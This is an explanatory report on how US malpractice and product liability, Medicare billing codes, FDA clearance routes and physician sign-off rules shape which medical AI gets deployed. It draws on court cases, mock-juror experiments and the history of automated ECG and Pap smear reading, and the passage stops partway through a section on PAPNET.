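# How liability, payment, clearance and sign-off rules shaped which medical AI was deployed

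## The four kinds of rule that decide whether a medical AI can be used

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or a list of symptoms, and produces a finding, a risk score or a recommendation. Whether an American clinic can use such a program, and for what, depends partly on how well it works and partly on four kinds of rule: who pays when the software contributes to an injury (liability), who earns money when a clinic uses it (payment), which uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker market it for (clearance), and whether a licensed clinician must record approval before the output takes effect (sign-off).

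Sign-off separates assistive AI, whose output a clinician must interpret before anyone acts on it, from autonomous AI, whose output stands as the clinical result without a clinician reviewing the case. The rules often determine which kind a program is. The same program for reading eye photographs could be either, depending on its label and on what insurers will pay for. Because the rules interact, changing who signs off usually changes who gets paid and whom the patient can sue.

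### Malpractice and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and by doing so caused an injury that led to losses money can compensate. The duty follows from having taken someone on as a patient. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done. Most contested cases are about the standard of care and causation, and both sides hire other doctors to testify on these questions.

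This test does not depend on the doctor's tools. Whether a radiologist misses a tumour unaided or after software marked the scan as clean, the question is much the same: would a careful radiologist have seen it? Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence and, in many states, for their own failures in choosing equipment or supervising staff. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most states the provider is still liable when a patient is harmed through an AI tool.

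Product liability is a maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The patient challenges the product instead of the doctor's conduct, and can allege a flaw in its manufacture or design, or a failure to warn. Liability for manufacturing flaws is generally strict, meaning the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Software fits this scheme badly. Every copy is identical, so manufacturing flaws hardly arise. In many states a design claim requires evidence of a safer alternative design, which is hard to produce for a neural network whose outputs its own engineers cannot fully explain. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product at all.

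A maker sued for failure to warn has an old defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor and owes the patient no separate warning, because the patient can only get the product through a doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. An adequate warning to the doctor defeats the claim even if the patient never heard of the danger. If the warning was inadequate, the patient must still show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did, and the claim can fail if the doctor testifies to having already known the risk.

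The doctrine covers only warnings, but having a doctor review the results helps the maker against other claims too, because the maker can argue that the doctor's careless reading caused the injury rather than the software. An instruction that a physician must review every result is therefore both a safety measure and a legal protection, and it costs the maker very little. A company that sells autonomous AI loses much of that protection. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, objects to the present arrangement. According to Tanner, it wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

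### Three routes through the FDA, and what each does to lawsuits

A company that wants to sell medical software as a device normally takes one of three routes, though Congress has exempted some software that only supports a clinician's decision. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company must also show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, usually without a new clinical trial. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the FDA usually decides within 90 review days, although the median AI device in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

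De Novo classification is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. Once the agency grants the request, the device becomes a predicate, so competitors can use the easier 510(k) route. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often means expensive trials.

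The choice of route also affects whether an injured patient can sue the maker. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This bar, called preemption, applies to lawsuits because a jury that finds a design defective under state law is in effect requiring a different design.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance does not block state-law suits over a device. *US Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that 510(k) review creates no federal requirements specific to the device, so there are none for a state verdict to conflict with.

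The U.S. Supreme Court considered PMA twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). A balloon catheter with premarket approval had burst inside Charles Riegel during an angioplasty, a procedure to widen a blocked artery. Justice Scalia wrote for an 8 to 1 majority that the 1976 law barred the family's claims. He distinguished the earlier case because 510(k) is "focused on equivalence, not safety", a passage that Gibson Dunn (2008) highlighted in its summary for clients. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that PMA now blocks: strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacture, labelling or sale. A patient can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's own requirements, since such a claim adds nothing to federal law. The Supreme Court has not ruled on De Novo devices.

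A maker therefore faces a tradeoff between PMA, which is slow and costly but protects it from most state lawsuits, and 510(k), which is cheap but leaves it exposed to them. That exposure is easier to accept when a doctor stands between the product and the patient.

### How a billing code divides the money

American insurers pay for medical services by code. The standard set is Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) owns and updates, and it gives each service a five-character code. The code only identifies the service, and each insurer still has to decide whether to cover it and at what price. The largest insurer is Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

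CMS divides many diagnostic tests into a technical component, which covers the machine, the staff and the supplies, and a professional component, which covers a physician's interpretation. If a patient has an MRI scan at a hospital and a radiologist reads it from an office across town, the hospital bills for the scan and the radiologist bills for the reading. If one practice supplies both in the same payment area, it can send a single "global" bill.

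The professional share can be large. The 2019 Medicare price for photographing the back of both eyes was $64.03, of which $38.35 was technical and $25.68, or 40 per cent, was for the interpretation (Savoy 2020, *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*). IDx-DR reads those photographs itself, and at the time practices billed for it under the same code, whose description includes an interpretation and report. The AMA later created a separate code, 92229, for the automated reading.

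To keep such cases apart, the AMA labels AI services by what the software puts out. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, has three labels:

- **Assistive** software supplies clinically relevant data but draws no conclusion. A physician has to interpret the result and write the report.
- **Augmentative** software produces a score, index or classification that differs in kind from what went in, such as an estimate of blood flow through a coronary artery calculated from a CT scan. It still offers no independent interpretation.
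- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

The AMA's autonomous label has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects it. Level II software must give a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for instance through an alert. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. The AMA uses "autonomous" more loosely than people ordinarily do, because at Level I a clinician still decides every case.

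The number of codes with one of these labels has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. But most AI services enter the code set under temporary codes meant for gathering data, and payment has come slowly. IntuitionLabs quotes trade reporting from mid-2024 that CMS had assigned payment for only around 10 AI devices, when the FDA's list had roughly 900.

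### Where the duty to sign comes from

In the United States, a doctor's duty to approve what a medical AI produces comes from four sources rather than one law, and a different body controls each source.

State licensing law is the oldest of the four. Every state allows only licensed people to diagnose and treat patients. Software has no licence, so a licensed person normally has to adopt its conclusion. Insurers add their own conditions. Under eCFR's *§ 415.120 Conditions for payment*, the federal rule for radiology, Medicare pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's medical record.

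Device labels are the third source. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, and if that use is to aid a physician, the maker may not market it as a replacement for one. The label binds the maker more than the doctor, who can generally use a device in ways the label does not mention. But if a doctor skips a review that the label calls for, a patient's lawyer can use that as evidence in a lawsuit. Finally, hospitals set their own policies on who may read which tests and who checks the readings, and these policies can be stricter than any regulator's rules.

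A company that persuades one of these bodies to drop the requirement still has to deal with the others. FDA authorisation for autonomous use does not oblige Medicare to pay for it, and neither the FDA nor Medicare can issue a medical licence.

### The electrocardiogram

The electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG) is a good example of how these rules work, because computer interpretation is an old and ordinary part of it. Electrodes on the skin record the heart's electrical activity as a tracing. Computers have interpreted these tracings since the 1960s, and a modern machine prints its reading at the top of the page before any doctor sees it.

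American billing still treats ECG interpretation as a physician's work. AAPC, a trade association for medical coders, lists three codes for a routine ECG with at least 12 leads: 93000 for the whole test, 93005 for the tracing alone, and 93010 for the interpretation and report alone. None is for interpretation by the machine. CMS's *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), the national coverage policy, covers ECG review and interpretation "only by a physician". It also covers computer analysis, under the same conditions as other ECG services.

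D3rx's *CPT Code 93010*, a billing company's digest of the official fee schedule, lists Medicare's 2026 national rate for the physician's reading as only $8.35. Medicare builds the fee from units worth $33.40 each: 0.17 of a unit for the physician's work, 0.07 for the costs of running a practice, and 0.01, or about 33 cents, for malpractice insurance. Medicare pays $15.36 for the whole test, according to D3rx's *CPT Code 93000*, which leaves about $7.01 for the tracing.

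To earn the $8.35, a doctor must write a complete report like one a specialist would prepare. Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, distinguishes this "interpretation and report" from a "review", which Medicare does not pay for separately. Priority Health, a private insurer, goes further in *ECG interpretation* and refuses to pay when the doctor has written only "ECG – normal". According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, the interpretation must be the doctor's own. But an insurer can check only the written report, and a doctor who rewords the machine's reading produces much the same report as one who studied the tracing.

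Doctors have competed for the fee for reading EKGs. Medicare normally pays for one reading per emergency patient, but hospitals often get two, because a cardiologist rereads the EKG after the emergency physician has acted on it. AAPC's *Routine EKGs* describes the two specialties fighting over who bills. CMS proposed to pay for whichever reading had guided the patient's treatment. Radiologists, who had the same dispute over X-rays, opposed every part of the plan, and some wanted payment to require board certification, according to the rule's text on the website of ACEP, the emergency physicians' college.

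The U.S. Congress included a section on interpreting electrocardiograms in its 1990 budget act, and from 1992 Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for the reading and treated it as part of the office visit. The *Medicare EKG Payment Restoration Act of 1993*, introduced that January, proposed to restore the fee and adjust the price of visits to reflect the change. A second bill with the same name drew 37 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's page on the *Medicare EKG Payment Restoration Act of 1993*, and that August's budget act restored the separate payment. The January bill's text does not mention computers. The argument was over whether doctors should get a separate fee for the reading, and doctors kept reading tracings throughout.

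The table covers the case in which no physician reads the tracing and the machine's interpretation stands alone. It uses Medicare's 2026 rates and assumes that Medicare would still pay for the tracing. Medicare generally pays 80 per cent of such a fee and the patient pays the rest.

| Party | Effect on money, per ECG | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Office doctor who owns the machine | Income falls from $15.36 to about $7.01 | Still owes the patient careful treatment, now based on a reading nobody checked |
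| Hospital cardiologist who reads tracings | Income falls from $8.35 to nothing | No longer faces suits over those readings |
| Hospital | Keeps its own payment for the tracing | Has to defend its decision to rely on the machine |
| Maker of the machine | Gains no fee, since Medicare pays it nothing per reading | Loses the doctor as intermediary, and 510(k) clearance does not block suits |
| Medicare | Saves about $6.68 | Pays for further care after missed disease or false alarms |
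| Patient | Saves about $1.67 | Loses a second look, and may have to sue a company instead of a doctor |

Few of those who could end the physician's reading would gain by doing so. Doctors would lose income, and the maker would take on risk without new revenue unless someone created a billing code for the machine's reading. Medicare would save a few dollars a test but would reopen a fight that doctors won in 1993.

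Accuracy only partly explains the payment rule. ECG programs make mistakes, particularly with irregular rhythms and pacemakers, and a physician who knows the patient will catch some of them, which is a good reason to keep a human reader for difficult tracings. But Medicare pays the same $8.35 for an obviously normal tracing as for a puzzling one, whether or not the physician corrects the program. Even if a program were perfect, the fee would stay the same until CMS or Congress changed it.

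### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 entries in September 2026, covering decisions up to 29 June. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive, so the true total is probably higher. IntuitionLabs counts 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,553 of the listed devices came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA, and that none uses generative AI. The protection from *Riegel* therefore covers only the 21 PMA devices, about one in 77.

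Authorisation is weak evidence that a device improves patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every device on the list up to December 2025 and found only three with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, or 76 per cent, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Mesko attributes radiology's lead to how well deep learning suits a specialty based on image data. Billing may also have helped, since radiologists were already paid a separate fee for their reading and still receive it when software assists them.

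## What courts, mock jurors and insurers do when a doctor uses AI

Few patients have sued a doctor over AI so far. Richard Anderson, who heads The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in America, had seen almost no such suits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Most of the evidence on how a jury would treat a doctor who used AI comes instead from experiments in which researchers ask members of the public to judge an invented lawsuit.

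AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 ordinary malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors, the kind of mistake that imaging software is supposed to prevent, featured in 71.3 per cent of radiology claims, against 27.6 per cent in other specialties. The average payment in a radiology claim was $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, up from about $184,000 in the two decades before.

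### The Alabama heart-screening case

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited a heart defect. His father had died of one the previous December. The clinic's owners, family doctors William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise employees typed them into the company's software. The software, which used no machine learning, compared the results with fixed protocols and produced a report that marked each one "normal" or "abnormal".

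Sampson's report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram himself, but he later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film while Sampson was alive. A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

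His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the doctors, their clinic and HeartWise for wrongful death. A judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and she appealed. The Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (SC-2022-0847) in May 2023. Justia publishes the full opinion.

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because of the licence, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court read that clause with the rest of the agreement and concluded that HeartWise had to enter the data correctly, supply accurate protocols and send back the report, while the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists. Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of failing to diagnose her husband, which the company had never agreed to do, and she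 had no evidence of a typing error or a faulty protocol.

Her own experts further weakened her case. A cardiologist she had hired testified that the program suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was not criticising HeartWise. Alabama's malpractice act was also a problem for her, because it governs errors of medical care, which were the errors she described. She had conceded that the act did not cover HeartWise because the company was not a health-care provider.

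HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its website, which the court revived because a jury could find that the company's advertising had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. That is roughly right about negligence but omits the fraud claim.

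The court also sent the negligence claims against the doctors back to the trial judge, but only because the doctors had never asked the judge to dismiss them. It did not decide whether a careful doctor would have questioned a normal report on a man with that family history, the question other doctors would most like a court to settle.

HeartWise's clause protected the company by putting the doctor between it and the patient, much as the learned intermediary doctrine does. But the court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its protocols, so a patient who could prove that the software itself was wrong might have a stronger case.

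### What other software cases have decided

The broadest review of the case law is *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, by the Stanford researchers Mello and Guha (2024). They went through 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some of them unrelated to medicine. Some of the medical cases concern software that manages care, such as *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which the court upheld a claim that a badly designed screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a drug when they had not. Others concern software that doctors consult, as in the Alabama case, or software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine, and the suit named the clinic, its physicians and a technician.

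Mello and Guha found that patients tend to lose when they can show that the software made an error but not how or why. Suing the doctor is also hard, because AI often performs better on some groups of patients than on others, which makes it difficult to prove that the doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. Courts seem to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about an infusion pump could apply to a cancer detector.

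*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) calls the signals from the case law "somewhat faint", and they do not seem to have become much stronger since. HLC's legal outlook for 2026, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, reports that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. Anderson similarly says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that American courts know how to handle suits against physicians and hospitals but have almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

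CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a July 2026 complaint that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The complaint concerns advice that a chatbot gave directly to a user, without a clinician's sign-off, so OpenAI would find it harder than HeartWise did to argue that a doctor made the final decision.

### Which combinations of advice and action create liability

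With so few rulings, legal scholars have had to reason from general malpractice law. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) does this with a grid of eight scenarios. In each, a doctor is choosing the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The scenarios differ in whether an AI system recommends the usual dose or an unusual one, whether that recommendation is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

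| AI recommends | For this patient, the AI is | Doctor | Patient | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Usual care | Right | Rejects | Suffers harm | **Yes** |
| Usual care | Wrong | Follows | Suffers harm | No |
| Usual care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects | Suffers harm | No |
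| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows | Suffers harm | **Yes** |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |

The patient suffers harm in four of the eight combinations, and the doctor is liable in the two that involved unusual care. Liability depends on the treatment the patient received and whether she suffered harm, not on what the AI recommended.

Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that the safest way for a doctor to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". That is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI will improve on current practice, because a doctor who ignores an AI's correct recommendation of an unusual dose is not liable, even though the patient is worse off.

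The answers could change as medical practice changes, because the standard of care depends on what careful doctors do. Once enough oncologists follow a dosing program, following it becomes defensible even when it recommends something unusual and turns out to be wrong. Ignoring the program would become risky more slowly, because courts commonly protect a doctor who keeps to a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts.

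The grid works better for choosing a treatment than for reading a scan. An oncologist can defend a dose by pointing to a guideline, but a radiologist who misses a bleed has no equivalent guideline to cite. If the software correctly flagged the bleed, the flag is some evidence that the bleed was visible.

### Experiments on choosing a treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the grid on potential jurors. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults online and gave each person one version of the chemotherapy story. The AI recommended either the usual dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers kept 1,356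 answers after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or had other problems.

Several of the same researchers later repeated the experiment and added Germany, where judges usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often settles a malpractice case. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives average ratings from both experiments. Higher numbers mean the decision was judged more reasonable.

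| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, mock jurors considered more than the dose, which was all Price and colleagues expected courts to consider. They rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. The lowest-rated doctor gave an unusual dose when the AI advised the usual one, so neither custom nor the AI's advice supported the decision. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law may be less of a barrier to using AI than scholars had feared, and might even encourage it.

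The American results were similar but weaker in 2023. The penalty for rejecting the usual dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the gap between accepting and rejecting the unusual dose was no longer statistically significant. The change could reflect different samples as easily as a change in attitudes. The German physicians were more lenient overall and rated the two doctors who accepted the AI's advice almost equally, whether the dose was usual or unusual.

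Nearly all the averages are also above 4, the middle of the scale, so most groups leaned towards calling the doctor's choice reasonable even after reading that it had harmed the patient. This is somewhat reassuring for doctors, although these ratings are not verdicts.

### Experiments on missed findings

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people for verdicts in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. NEJM AI published the study in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design. In one version, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, the AI had either caught the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

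In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did. That difference is small enough to be chance, so software that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection. The share rose to 72.9 per cent when the AI had caught the bleed. In the chest case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed.

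Telling participants about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. Some learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans marked clear that actually show disease. This reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise think of AI as magic that gets everything right. A defence lawyer could use this result now, if the hospital knows the error rate of the software it bought.

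The team's next experiment, which Nature Health published in March 2026, varied only the radiologist's routine. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, describes the case that all 282 participants read. An AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already on the screen. The others were told that the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

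Of the 142 people who read about a single look, 106 (74.7 per cent) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 per cent) who read about two looks. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent from the earlier experiment, where the radiologist had no AI, so reading the scan unaided first seems to have removed most or all of the penalty.

A hospital could adopt this routine now, but somebody would have to pay for the radiologist's extra time, because Medicare's fee for interpreting a scan is the same whether the radiologist reads it once or twice. The extra reading might also help patients by countering automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The experiment could not test that, because the radiologist in the story misses the bleed either way. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would protect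 a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, brought the mock-jury findings to a wider audience in November. The headline needs a qualification, because the experiments measured only the legal risk of disagreeing with AI and being wrong. In all of the mock-jury stories where the doctor overruled the AI, the doctor was wrong and the patient was hurt. When a radiologist overrules a false alarm, the patient avoids unnecessary tests and nobody sues.

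### Does liability give doctors a reason to avoid AI?

Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, has modelled how a doctor might respond to this kind of risk. In his model, the doctor decides whether to consult an AI before choosing a treatment. Consulting it reduces the doctor's uncertainty about what the patient needs, but also creates a recommendation that a court can later compare with what the doctor did.

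An AI's recommendation will probably match the doctor's judgment in a straightforward case, so consulting it is legally safe but adds little. The two are more likely to differ when a case is puzzling. The doctor must then either depart from the usual treatment or reject the AI's recommendation, and either choice could look bad in court if the patient does poorly. A doctor who wants to limit that risk uses AI for easy cases and avoids it in hard ones, where its advice would be most useful.

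The logic is sound, but its importance depends on how the penalty for overruling AI compares with the mistakes AI prevents. Bernstein's brain-bleed figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 bleeds and each leads to a jury trial. At the 56 per cent rate for cases without AI, the radiologist loses 56 trials. Suppose instead that software flags 80 of those bleeds and the radiologist accepts 60 of the flags. The radiologist still misses 20 bleeds that the software flagged and 20 that it didn't. The radiologist loses 72.9 per cent of trials in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, or about 25 in total.

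Each remaining mistake carries more legal risk on average, but there are far fewer of them. With this software, the radiologist would have to overrule nearly four out of five correct flags before losing as many trials as with no AI. This calculation leaves out the time spent on false alarms. It also assumes that a flag on file doesn't make lawyers more willing to take a case, though it probably does. Even so, a radiologist who pays reasonable attention to good software seems likely to be legally safer with it.

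Dai's argument is stronger for treatment decisions, where the AI's advice may be no more certain than the doctor's. It applies only where doctors can choose whether to consult the AI. If a hospital runs software on every scan, the radiologist can only choose whether to disagree with it.

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks the law also discourages that. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that radiologists have reason to go along with a flag they doubt, and that patients then suffer anxiety and discomfort from unnecessary follow-up. This is plausible, but his team's experiments measured jurors' judgments, not radiologists' behaviour.

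### What insurers do, and what doctors fear

Malpractice insurers generally set premiums by a doctor's specialty, location and claims history. Because there have been almost no AI claims, they have little basis for charging doctors who use AI more or less. Anderson warns doctors that following AI advice that departs from the current standard of care can put them in legal jeopardy. This matches the grid, where a doctor who follows wrong advice to do something unusual is liable. Bernstein's jurors, however, punished radiologists for not following the AI, which is nearly the opposite lesson. A doctor who took both seriously would accept the software's flags on scans and be wary of unusual treatment advice.

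Some insurers offer training and advice on using AI. NSO, which sells malpractice cover to nurses, hosts a set of slides by Mello called *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The slides start with the example of a nurse whose hospital uses software to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scans 60 factors in the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk reaches 25 per cent.

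Other insurers' material is closer to advertising. In the summary of its *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, Indigo asks which doctors are "already in the crosshairs". Indigo sells malpractice insurance to doctors, so its tone is poor evidence of how many claims there are. There is also malpractice cover for AI itself. Doctronic has a policy for its software, which renews prescriptions in Utah.

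For hospitals, contracts may matter more than insurance for now. Mello and Guha point out that hospitals have bargaining power because many AI companies are competing for their business and patient data. They suggest contracts under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output, the hospital pays for careless deployment or misuse, and a minimum level of insurance is required. A small company with neither insurance nor money when a claim arrives could not keep its promise to pay. The AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance.

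Evidence about doctors' fears comes mainly from small groups. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the grid, and her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. According to Medical Economics (2025), the surgeons generally accepted that final responsibility would stay with them. They did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

Physicians who discussed AI in psychiatry were more uneasy. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* quotes one who asked "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another thought a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. They disagreed over whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. Interviews like these show that some physicians have fairly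 specific worries about liability, but not how common those worries are or whether they stop anyone from using AI.

### From mock verdicts to settlements

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, which somewhat weakens the case for applying the mock-juror results to real disputes. The results are still relevant because, as Tobia and colleagues note, both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. If a patient has a 56 per cent chance of winning $1 million, the claim is worth about $560,000 before legal costs. If the AI flagged the bleed and the chance is 72.9 per cent, the same claim is worth $729,000, or 30 per cent more. Lawyers who believed Bernstein's figures could build that difference into a settlement.

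The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their exact size. Mock jurors read a short account online and answer alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from each side and deliberate together. A good expert could explain why a radiologist might reasonably have dismissed the AI's flag. A judge may also end the case before it reaches a jury. The direction is more credible because Bernstein's team found a similar result in two separate samples for a bleed that the AI had flagged.

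The evidence that settlements change doctors' behaviour is weaker, because settlements are usually private and other doctors rarely learn what an ignored flag cost a colleague. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice norms reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and the risk management of insurers and institutions. If so, a hospital's lawyers could change how its radiologists use AI well before any jury decides a real case.

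## Automated Pap smear reading and automated sedation, 1990s to 2016

Patients have brought few lawsuits over AI, but by the 1990s they had brought many over misread Pap smears, so the laboratories that read the smears looked like an obvious market for automation. Two decades later, Johnson & Johnson tried to sell hospitals a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies, but in that case financial incentives worked against adoption. The FDA approved both kinds of system through premarket approval (PMA), its most demanding route.

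### Missed cancers and the 100-slide limit

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A laboratory technician searches it under a microscope for what may be a few abnormal cells among many thousands. The technician passes suspicious slides to a pathologist but can report normal ones without a doctor seeing them. Doctors therefore had no fee to lose on normal smears, unlike cardiologists, who are paid to read normal ECGs.

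Laboratories may have missed as many as a third of abnormal smears, according to University of Florida (1996), when about 4,900 American women a year were dying of cervical cancer. A missed smear made a strong malpractice case because laboratories had to keep the slides for years, and a woman's lawyer could give hers to an expert who already knew that she had developed cancer and what to look for. In 1995 Milwaukee prosecutors charged a laboratory, Chem-Bio, with reckless homicide over the misread smears of two women who had died.

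Congress had already tightened the rules after newspapers reported in 1987 that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them rush. Under the regulations that followed, a technician may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and someone must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the slides first read as normal. A technician who reads 100 slides in eight hours has just under five minutes for each. The re-examination is a weak safeguard, because a tenth of those slides, chosen more or less at random, will contain only about a tenth of the mistakes.

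Both rules helped anyone selling automation. A laboratory at the limit could not take on more work without hiring, and the re-examination added work but brought in no extra fee. Mark Rutenberg, who ran Neuromedical Systems, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* that 30 laboratories called him on a slow day, wanting a machine he could not yet sell.

### PAPNET's second look

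Rutenberg's machine was PAPNET, which the FDA approved in November 1995. FDA (1996) described it as an aid to re-examining smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, the plan before approval was for the laboratory to send its normal slides to a centre run by Neuromedical, where the software would pick out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each slide and enlarge them for a person to check. PAPNET was thus assistive, since the software only selected cells for a second person to check after the first had read the slide.

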